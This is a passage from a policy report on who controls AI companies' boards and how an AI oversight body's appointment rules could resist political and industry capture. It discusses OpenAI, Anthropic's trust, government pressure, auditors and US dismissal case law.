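Three groups might gain control of an AI company's board. The founder or chief executive may fill it with friends, or hold special shares that carry most of the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes with less than 15 percent of the shares. Investors may replace directors who put safety ahead of profit. A government may use contracts, lawsuits or its own shareholding to get the decisions it wants. Only government control is political capture. Founders and investors are supposed to have influence over a company, so their control is a problem mainly where the company has promised the public something that conflicts with their interests.

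Special voting shares for the founders keep out both hostile investors and buyers acting for a government, but they make the founders almost impossible to remove. Alternatively, a trust or foundation can elect the directors, typically through a separate class of shares that carries this right, so other shareholders cannot vote its directors out. The protection then depends on how the trustees are chosen.

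### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and from 2019 the charity's board also controlled the business that sold its models. No investor could elect or dismiss a director, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no board seat. The directors chose their own successors. In 2023 three of them left, and the remaining six could not agree on replacements.

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman as chair. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no details. Within three days Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever,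 threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. On 21 November the directors agreed to take Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

These directors had stronger formal protection than almost any regulator in this report. Nobody could dismiss them, and they acted within their legal powers. They lost because almost all the staff would have left if they had refused to give in. The chief executive won with help from the largest investor, and no government was involved.

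The two sides still disagree about why Altman was dismissed. Toner said in 2024 that he had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. According to the board's summary, the review found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dispute to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The review is weak evidence for either side because the new directors owed their seats to the settlement and did not publish it in full. The old directors might have kept the support of more staff if they had set out their charges and heard Altman's answer before dismissing him. US law requires both steps before a president dismisses a governor of the Federal Reserve.

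### What two attorneys general required

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI's charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation's shares alone would not be enough to elect a board in an ordinary vote, so it also has special rights to appoint all the company's directors and to remove them at any time.

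The foundation's directors choose their own successors. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all of them, including Altman, the chief executive, also sat on the company's board. Most of the people who could dismiss the company's directors were therefore those directors themselves.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the plan, because they supervise charities in those states. Both obtained conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's safety and security committee can require changes to a model or stop its release. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including Kolter,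 did not also serve on the company's board. OpenAI must also give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

Two independent directors are better than one, but they can't outvote the others. The committee's power to stop a release is a more useful condition because using it doesn't require dismissing the chief executive. However, a board that shares many members with the company's board can still remove the committee's members at will.

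The foundation also has a financial interest in the company it oversees. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in 2025, which made the foundation's shares worth about $130 billion. The foundation's grants depend on that value, so a director who stops a profitable model would reduce the money available for its other work. The pressure to favour growth is the same even though the foundation plans to spend this money on public purposes such as health research.

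### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic set up a trust with no financial interest in the company to choose most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. The number it elects was to grow in stages and reach a majority of the board within four years. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) calls this Anthropic's main innovation, since the company was otherwise an ordinary public benefit corporation.

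Anthropic's board had seven seats before the company's stock market listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), common shareholders elected the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House. The trust's fourth seat was empty in early October 2026.

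That vacancy moved control of the board from the trust to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the trustees filled it. The trust's directors would have had a four-to-three majority on a full board. While the seat was empty, the board could split three to three, and the company's charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed shortly before the debut, the trust can elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. That number includes empty seats, so a vacancy could again leave the trust's directors without a majority of the sitting directors.

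The seven co-founders received a new share, Class F, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Public investors share the other 49.9 percent, however many shares they own. Shareholders had learned of the plan in September, when the company asked them to approve it, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Special voting shares are common among new technology companies. Of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had them, according to a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

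If a majority of Anthropic's founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes. The share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their holding company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. An investor who wanted to replace the board would have to win at least two annual elections. But no investor could win control this way while the trust elects a majority of the board, so the staggering would matter most if the trust had also lost its share.

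The founders keep other ways to influence the board. Because the trust controls the election of most directors, Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on its nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes, so its power depends almost entirely on choosing good directors.

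| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who elects the directors | Shareholders, one vote per share | The OpenAI Foundation | The trust elects a majority; the founders' share normally decides the rest |
| Who chooses the electors | Anyone can buy shares | The foundation's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose their successors, after consulting the company |
| Electors' financial interest | Direct | About 26 percent of the company in 2025 | None |
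| Main threat from inside | A chief executive whom investors like | Overlapping boards | The founders |

### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that large enough supermajorities of its stockholders could change its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. The company defended the arrangement as a way to correct mistakes in an untested design. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the listing, objected that the company had not published the thresholds. Without them, outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

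The objection was fair, and publishing the company's charter did not fully answer it. The charter that loops examined gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, and the trust's share could not be converted into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. Any power to dissolve the trust would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

The listing seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to people inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. The employees received their own class of stock, Class E, which votes on only a few matters. On this reading, an outside investor can no longer buy enough shares to abolish the trust, which is an improvement. But the employees are the only check on the founders, and they may not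 be an impartial one. In 2023, OpenAI's employees overwhelmingly backed a popular chief executive in his dispute with outsiders. Anthropic's employees also own shares, so they might object to a safety decision for the same reasons as an investor.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its membership supports this. Lichtenberg names four trustees in October 2026, none of whom made a career in AI safety research. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty. But trustees choose directors and do not test models, so experience of running institutions may be more useful to them than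 a background in safety research.

### Trustees who choose their successors

When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, joined the trust, Anthropic said that new trustees are "selected by existing Trustees, in consultation with Anthropic". This procedure is strong at some of the eight steps of the appointment chain and depends on trusting a few people at others.

The trust's best feature is its rule that trustees may have no financial stake in the company, which removes the most obvious reason to put profit first. Nomination is also well protected, because no minister or investor can nominate a trustee. Pakistan's reform, which let judges choose judges, is the closest evidence that this can increase independence, although they were choosing within their own profession and had professional standards to apply.

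The search and consent steps are weaker. Anthropic does not advertise the posts or publish a shortlist, and no outside body has to agree to the choice. The only party outside the trust with a formal role is the company, whose leaders the trust exists partly to oversee. "Consultation" could mean that the founders suggest people they like, in which case the trust will gradually come to resemble them, or only that they can point out a conflict of interest, which does little harm.

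Trustees serve one-year terms, shorter than those of any public body described so far. Such short terms would be dangerous if a government decided on renewals. Here the other trustees decide, which keeps ministers out but means a dissenter may not be reappointed. Suppose three of the five trustees want to approve a director whom the other two oppose. The three can outvote them now and, within a year, replace both with people who agree. On a board with single five-year terms, the two would keep their seats for another two and a half years on average. With one-year terms, the trust may lose its internal disagreements without anyone noticing.

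Turnover has been high. Only one of the five original trustees from 2023, Shah, was still serving in October 2026. Another, Paul Christiano, left to join the US AI Safety Institute. Cuéllar joined in early 2026 and was no longer a trustee nine months later. Some of these people left because of conflicts with other jobs, and nothing suggests that the company pushed anyone out. Still, frequent departures give the remaining trustees and their advisers more chances to change the trust.

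The trust can continue with vacancies, but four trustees can split two against two, and they might then be unable to fill the fifth seat or an empty seat on the board. Because the trust agreement is secret, outsiders also can't check what happens in a tie or on what grounds trustees can lose their posts.

Self-selection can also entrench a mistake. Voters can remove a government that appoints bad regulators, but they can't remove a trust that has chosen badly. The only obvious remedy is the founders' power to overrule the trust with the employees' support, and using it would destroy the trust's intended independence. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on the whole structure. OpenAI's board also looked powerful, but it turned out to be weaker than it looked when it tried to use its power. Anthropic's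 trust has so far not opposed the founders in a public dispute, so nobody can tell whether it would win one.

### How governments reach a board

Governments rarely need a vote to influence a company, and neither trusts nor founders' shares were designed mainly to guard against them. They can also make directors with political connections more attractive to the company itself. In January 2025 Meta elected Dana White, a mixed martial arts promoter and close friend of Donald Trump, to its board. Zuckerberg described him as an admired entrepreneur who had built a worldwide brand. Later that month Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, paid $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the 2021 suspension of his accounts. It had also dropped its fact-checking programme in the United States. When a reporter asked Trump whether the company was responding to his threats, he said "probably".

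There is no evidence that the government asked for White's appointment, and one friend of the president cannot decide much on a board that Zuckerberg controls. But the case shows how a president could influence a board without giving an instruction. Zuckerberg can elect any director he wants, so the president would have to persuade only him.

In September 2025 Trump also called on Microsoft to fire Lisa Monaco, its head of global affairs and a former senior official under President Biden. He argued that she was a danger to national security because of the company's large government contracts. Microsoft declined to comment. Monaco was not a director, but a company that fires an executive under such pressure would find it hard to refuse the same demand about a board member.

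Contracts gave the government more direct leverage over Anthropic. In early 2026 the Defense Department insisted on being able to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted to keep exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government argued that a private supplier could not have a veto over military decisions, and that existing law already restricted such uses. The company answered that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with links to foreign adversaries.

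Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related order while it considered the case. Anthropic kept its two exceptions, so the pressure did not give the government control. But OpenAI reached an agreement with the Defense Department within hours of Trump's order, which shows how a government can reward a competitor instead. OpenAI said its contract contained similar limits.

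The trust had elected Liddell to Anthropic's board that same month. He was a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, so he would probably fail the executive ties criterion that researchers apply to central bank governors. But the trust chose him, not the government, and a company in a dispute with the government has good reason to want a director whom officials will talk to. He also has long experience as a finance executive at Microsoft and General Motors. In October he was one of two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL, so his appointment matters for more than the company's relations with Washington. A director with political connections can argue the company's case to officials or pass on what they want from it, and the appointment record doesn't show which to expect.

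A government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 Trump demanded that Lip-Bu Tan, the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan replied that he had always followed the highest legal and ethical standards, and he met Trump a few days later. By the end of the month the government had agreed to take about 10 percent of Intel, mostly in return for subsidies it had already promised, and Tan kept his job.

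Intel welcomed the government's investment but warned its shareholders that the stake could hurt sales abroad. The government described itself as a passive investor, took no seat on the board, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. That agreement protects the current directors. If the government's 10 percent always supports them, a rival campaign needs about 56 percent of the remaining votes to win. This gives the directors some reason to keep the government happy.

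China's government has gone further with a smaller stake. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. ByteDance, which develops AI models and owns TikTok's original technology, said that Chinese rules on online news required the arrangement and that it did not affect its business outside China. The other two directors can outvote the state's appointee, but most directors would hesitate to oppose someone who represents the state.

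Elected attorneys general used the threat of a lawsuit to reach a settlement that set conditions for OpenAI's board. This was not political capture, because they acted under charity law and published the terms. A later attorney general could still use the same supervisory powers to punish the company over a political dispute, but publishing the terms would make that easier to detect.

A government could also put pressure on trustees who own no shares, because most have other jobs. In 2025, the federal government froze more than $2 billion in research funding for Harvard, where Stubbs works. Nobody has reported pressure on a trustee through an employer, but a rule against financial interests in Anthropic would not prevent it.

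### Auditors that the companies hire

Outside auditors could give a board information that does not come from the company's own managers. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms for the companies as "police yourselves". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

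In December the White House announced that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). So each company will choose its auditor before the standards for its controls are due.

A company that hires an auditor can normally decline to renew the contract. Only six companies have committed to hiring one, so an audit firm that angers one of them has few other potential customers. The firm is in a similar position to a regulator hoping for a second term, except that the company it oversees decides on the renewal, so the risk is more of industry capture than of political capture.

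Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may do them.

Financial auditing offers a partial answer. At companies listed in the United States, a committee of independent directors must appoint the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work, so the chief executive cannot simply choose a lenient firm. A company that dismisses its auditor must disclose this within four business days and report any recent disagreements, and the auditor can state publicly whether it agrees. Companies can still dismiss their auditors, but these disclosures make suspicious dismissals easier to notice.

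An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat a sample of the measurements. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the factories also polluted less. Because the researchers changed several rules together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from changing who chose the auditors. Pollution readings are also easier to check than assessments of an AI model's risks.

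Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. If the government then selected or approved the auditors instead of leaving the choice to companies, it could favour firms that were lenient towards its allies and strict towards its critics. The recent history of the US body that supervises financial auditors shows that this concern is realistic. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints that body's board and can dismiss its members. The commission removed the chair in 2021, a few months after Biden became president, and the next chair left in 2025 at the request of the commission's new Republican head.

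## Designing an appointment procedure for an AI oversight body

A legislature that wanted to protect an AI oversight body could copy the appointment rules of a central bank, a court or a nuclear regulator. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Governments face the same short-term temptations over AI as over interest rates or news coverage.
2. The procedures reduce interference.
3. The law allows them.
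4. Their costs are acceptable.

One objection to the comparison of temptations is that AI is a matter of national power, so a government that dismisses a worrying test result may be thinking about decades of competition with China rather than the next election. That may be true, but it affects who should decide whether to release a model and doesn't justify altering the result. A government with good reasons to accept a risk still needs to know how large it is. The objection is therefore a reason to leave release decisions to ministers and protect only the people who measure the risk.

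No appointment procedure has strong evidence behind it, and politicians who cannot dismiss officials may choose more loyal ones. But a legislature has to adopt some rule, and the moderate evidence for long single terms and protection from dismissal is stronger than any evidence for letting a single minister dismiss officials at will.

In most parliamentary states, an ordinary statute can create all of these rules. This is harder in the United States, because the Supreme Court now limits what Congress can do. The drawbacks are disputed everywhere, since voters lose some control and most experts have ties to AI companies.

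### The democratic objection and Tucker's tests

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Slaughter*, raised the democratic objection that when officials use power badly, the people should know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, supports independent central banks but shares the concern. He writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that "we cannot vote out our unelected governors" and that judges cannot fix this.

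Tucker's 2018 book *Unelected Power* proposes seven tests for when a legislature should delegate to unelected officials, and Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints them. Tucker looks for a policy that politicians cannot credibly promise to stick to. The need for expertise is not a reason to delegate, because experts can advise a minister who then decides. The table applies the tests to two kinds of AI body.

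| Tucker's test | A body that tests and publishes | A body that licenses models |
|---|---|---|
| The legislature can specify the goal | Yes, if the law lists what to measure | Not yet, because nobody has agreed on an acceptable level of risk |
| Public preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost | Probably | Major cost, but no stable preferences |
| Politicians cannot credibly commit to the policy | Yes; they may hide an awkward result | Yes; they may make exceptions for a favoured company |
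| The tools should work, and outside experts can judge them | Partly | Partly, and mistakes cost more |
| The body makes no big choices about values or who gains and loses | Mostly | No |
| The legislature can oversee the body | Yes, if it can see classified results | Yes, but with more difficulty |
| Prestige gives officials a reason to stick to the goal | Plausible | Plausible |

"Make AI safe" is too vague a goal, and financial regulation has a similar difficulty. Money and Banking notes that US law gives the Federal Reserve no measurable target for financial stability, and that much of the relevant information is confidential to individual firms. Tucker suggests that a legislature could set a maximum expected frequency for severe crises.

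For AI, a limit of this kind would be almost impossible to check. Suppose the law allowed a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. A regulator that met the limit would have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and one that let the risk rise to ten times the limit would still have a 90 percent chance. After ten years without a catastrophe, parliament would therefore have very little evidence of whether its regulator had met the limit.

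A testing goal can be much more precise. For example, the law could require the body to test every model above a certain size for listed abilities and publish the results within 60 days of the model's release. Parliament could count the late and missing reports, and other researchers could repeat the tests.

An independent tester can also help voters hold the government to account, because voters cannot blame a government for allowing a dangerous model if the government controls what they learn about it. This reply to Roberts does not work for licensing, where an independent body would take the decision away from the government. It is also incomplete for testing, because choosing what to measure is a form of power. A body that measured how much models help with cyberattacks but ignored lost jobs would influence which of the two the public worried about. The legislature should therefore decide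 which subjects the body tests, and let the body choose the methods.

Tucker wants a body with several goals to have a clear ranking of them. The U.S. House of Representatives' draft bill on the US testing centre lacks one. It would require the centre to measure AI's risks and also to "ensure continued leadership" by the United States in AI. The centre's director would have to decide what to do when publishing a risk would hurt an American company. *Unelected Power* (2018), The American Interest's review of Tucker's book, criticises this kind of delegation because it only moves a political dispute to a place where voters have less say.

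The economist Diane Coyle disputed Tucker's application of the tests to competition policy, and Luigi Zingales replied in ProMarket that she had mischaracterised his point. Because economists disagree about the results for competition policy, the entries in the table are best read as rough judgements.

### Experts with ties to AI companies

Many people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. Excluding all these people would reduce industry capture but could make political capture easier. Suppose 100 people are qualified to lead the tests, of whom 70 recently worked for AI companies, 20 work for the government and 10 work elsewhere. A ban on company ties would leave 30 candidates, two thirds of whom depend on the government for their careers.

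To address the shortage, the House draft would let the centre pay up to 15 experts as much as the vice president earns, which is still well below what AI companies offer their best researchers. It also calls for a yearly report on staffing gaps, with recommendations on temporary assignments from outside government. An expert on loan from an AI company would be useful but would expect to return to that company.

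It seems better to restrict current interests than past jobs. The rules could require members to sell their shares in AI companies, stay out of decisions about a former employer for two years, and wait a year after leaving, on full pay, before joining a company the body tests. A board of five that needs three members to act could include at most two people who had recently worked for AI companies, so that it could still decide a case in which both had to step aside.

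The case of Collin Burns suggests that the rules should be public before the search begins and should apply to every company. Not every member needs to be able to run the tests, since staff can do that while the board decides on the methods and defends the results.

### Would a US testing body exercise executive power?

Under *Slaughter*, whether Congress can protect the members of an AI oversight body from dismissal probably depends on whether the body exercises executive power. The Court held that an agency does so when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An AI regulator that wrote binding rules, imposed fines or sued companies would almost certainly qualify. One that refused licences probably would too, because it would be applying the law to a particular company.

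A body that only tests models and publishes the results has a better chance of protecting its members from being fired. The Court contrasted the power to sue with "investigative and informative" powers, which may only help Congress legislate. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026) concludes that Congress can probably still protect members of boards that only investigate and report, such as the Commission on Civil Rights and the Chemical Safety Board. Appeals court judge Gregory Katsas had already suggested that protection might survive only for agencies with "purely advisory functions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*.

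The government could argue in response that a body with the power to force companies to hand over models might count as executive, since the *Slaughter* opinion describes investigative powers as "quintessentially executive". It could also argue that a tester that mainly served the White House would struggle to claim it was helping Congress, and that if the law banned any model that failed the body's tests, the body would in effect be deciding who got a licence.

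The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board shows that a modest role does not by itself protect members from dismissal. The board reviews the executive branch's actions and advises the president and Congress. President Trump dismissed two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and a district court found the dismissals unlawful. In July 2025 the D.C. Circuit suspended that ruling during the appeal in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The judges reasoned that a limit on dismissal needs "very clear and explicit language", which the board's statute did not contain. They would infer such a limit only for bodies that decide cases, much as courts do. The order therefore did not settle whether an explicit limit would be constitutional for such a board.

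The question was still open in late 2026, and no court has ruled on a body that tests AI. Birle (2026) reports in *DC Circuit weighs Trump's takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that an appeals court heard arguments in November about Trump's bid to remove members of two little-known boards. That month, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged a court to protect the privacy board and warned that the board's case could affect other agencies.

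### Proposals for new AI bodies

Of the recent American proposals, Cass Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) deals most directly with independence. Sunstein recommends a five-member commission, which he expects to deliberate better than a single head. He thinks there is a good argument for making it independent, but doubts that Congress still can. Instead, the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Sunstein admits that nobody could enforce the promise. It would make a dismissal more embarrassing, but it would not bind the next president, and the president who made it would be most tempted to break it when the commission published something awkward.

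In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The president can dismiss the head of an ordinary department at will, so this one would have great power but little independence. Tucker would probably prefer it to an independent agency, because his principles would not let such an agency bring criminal prosecutions. But a president could use the department to block a critic's model and approve a friend's.

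The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal from June 2026, would require audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also put existing federal AI programmes into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). When oversight relies on audits, the choice of auditor may matter more than that of an agency head. The House draft on the testing centre does not protect the director, but it would let the commerce secretary study whether to turn the centre into a separate agency within the department.

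Two proposals from 2025 left even more to ministers. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the energy secretary to run a compulsory testing programme for advanced models, although the Energy Department also promotes AI research. In Britain, a bill that Lord Holmes reintroduced would have required the government to create an AI Authority by regulation, so the minister would also have written the appointment rules.

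In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes a temporary bipartisan commission, with members from inside and outside government, to work out what the government's role should be. She cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. Such a commission would be a good place to settle appointment rules, because it would not have to run the body it designed.

### Two specimen procedures

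The two procedures below are for a five-member board that tests models and publishes the results. A ministry or executive agency would issue any licenses or fines.

| Step | Parliamentary state | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Separate public body with its own statute | Part of the legislative branch; reports to Congress |
| Eligibility | No recent ministers, legislators or party officials; no AI shares; at most two members recently from AI companies | The same, and at most three members from one party |
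| Search | Open competition; a panel chosen by the science academy, the audit office and the civil service commission publishes a ranked list of three | Open competition; a panel chosen by the National Academies and the comptroller general publishes a list of three |
| Nomination | Minister, from the list | President, who may depart from the list |
| Consent | Two thirds of a parliamentary committee; after 90 days without agreement, the panel's first choice takes the seat | Senate majority |
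| Term | One term of seven years; a seat opens about every 17 months | The same, but members may stay up to a year longer if nobody replaces them |
| Reappointment | None | None |
| Dismissal | Serious misconduct or incapacity, after a written charge and a hearing, and only with the consent of two thirds of the committee | The same grounds, charge and hearing, but only Congress may dismiss, by joint resolution |
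| Vacancy | Members choose an acting chair from among themselves; three members are a quorum | The same |

The 90-day rule is meant to prevent a deadlock like the one over Spain's judicial council. Suppose that, on the earlier scale from 0 (a very strict regulator) to 10 (a very lenient one), the minister wants a 9, the deciding committee member wants a 5, and the panel lists candidates at 8, 6 and 5, with the 6 ranked first. The member will refuse the 8, because waiting brings the 6. The minister gets the 6 and gains nothing from delay. But this gives the panel a lot of power, so both sides will try to influence it. Having three separate institutions choose its members makes the panel harder to influence.

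The American procedure has to be more cautious. The list doesn't bind the president because the Supreme Court has not decided whether a binding list would be lawful. Congressional leaders could perhaps appoint the members of a body that only informs, but if a court later found that the board exercised executive power, those appointments would be invalid. Having the president nominate members and the Senate confirm them avoids that risk, but the government can then cite the president's role as evidence that the board belongs to the executive branch.

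Placing the board in the legislative branch, like Congress's audit office, also limits what it can do. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can dismiss may not carry out the laws. The board therefore could not issue fines, and if a company refused it access to a model, the Justice Department would have to sue for it. A president could protect a favoured company by telling the department not to sue.

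Congress should also plan for the possibility that the courts strike down the limit on dismissing board members. According to the *Slaughter* opinion, the Court has usually struck out an unlawful limit on dismissal and left the rest of the law in place. The president would then control a board that kept all its powers. The law could therefore require the board to send copies of its raw test results to the audit office from the start.

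### Five attacks

To appoint a loyalist in the parliamentary state, the government needs a candidate who makes the panel's list and wins the votes of two thirds of the committee. A governing party with 55 percent of the committee's seats cannot supply those votes alone, but one with 67 percent can, as happened with Hungary's Media Council. Even then, it can fill only one seat every 17 months unless members resign, so gaining a majority can take up to 4.2 years. The American version is weaker if the president's party controls the Senate, because then only the party limit and the embarrassment of ignoring a published list restrain the president. Neither procedure excludes a well-qualified candidate whose loyalty nobody knows about.

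*Early dismissal.* In May 2025 Shira Perlmutter, the head of the US Copyright Office, published a draft report questioning the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. The next day a White House official told her she was fired, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Lets Copyright Office Head Stay in Job for Now*. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove the motive, since Trump had also just dismissed her superior, the librarian of Congress.

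Perlmutter argued that she worked for the legislative branch. The government replied that she was part of the executive because she issued regulations and enforced copyright law, SCOTUSblog reported. An appeals court let her stay in office during the case. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place without deciding who was right, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The administration has since asked the appeals court again to let it remove her, Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports.

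A testing board without regulatory powers would have a stronger case than hers. But LeBlanc and Felten did not keep their seats during their case, even though this left the privacy board without a quorum. The American version therefore has only a reasonable chance of surviving this attack. The parliamentary version should survive it unless the government has enough committee votes to dismiss a member or enough seats in parliament to change the law.

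In 2017 the president made his budget director acting head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Money and Banking describes as a sharp political change. The bureau did not depend on Congress for its budget, but that did not help, because the president could choose who filled the vacancy. In both specimens the remaining members choose the acting chair, so a president could not use a vacancy this way.

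A US president could still nominate nobody and wait for the board to shrink. If one member's term ends just as the president takes office and nobody resigns, the extra year keeps that seat filled through the president's first year. The next two seats become empty 2.4 and 3.8 years into the presidency, which leaves two members and no quorum for the last months of a four-year presidency. If the first term ends 17 months into the presidency instead, the board keeps its quorum until after the next inauguration. Staff should be able to publish finished tests without a vote, so that vacancies on the board do not prevent publication.

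A government can create a shadow reporting line by leaving the members in place and telling them, or their staff, what to do. Appointment rules cannot prevent such instructions, though they may make officials more willing to refuse them. In 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to "regularly consult with and coordinate policies and priorities" with the White House, as quoted in WBHM's *Appeals court rules Trump can fire board members of independent agencies*. Some contact is necessary because testers need intelligence about threats and the government needs early warnings.

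Tucker argues that any power to override an agency should be explicit in law, and that politicians who use it should have to tell the legislature and the public. The AI body's statute could require the board to log every request from ministers or the White House about a test and send the log to a legislative committee each month. Staff who report requests missing from the log would need legal protection. These rules would make a hint over the telephone riskier to give and easier to refuse, though they would not prevent it.

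A government that cannot control the board may try to abolish it or ban it from publishing its findings. No appointment rule stops a legislature from repealing the statute. The five-year limit in the House draft would abolish the board automatically unless Congress acted. A government can also cut the budget until the board can test very little.

### Protection beyond appointments

A secure budget is the best defence against gradual abolition through funding cuts. Tucker recommends sparing independent agencies from frequent budget votes. A legislature could approve the oversight body's budget for five years at a time, or fund it through a compulsory fee on AI companies. Companies should not be able to withhold the fee or choose who tests their systems, otherwise the fee would invite industry capture.

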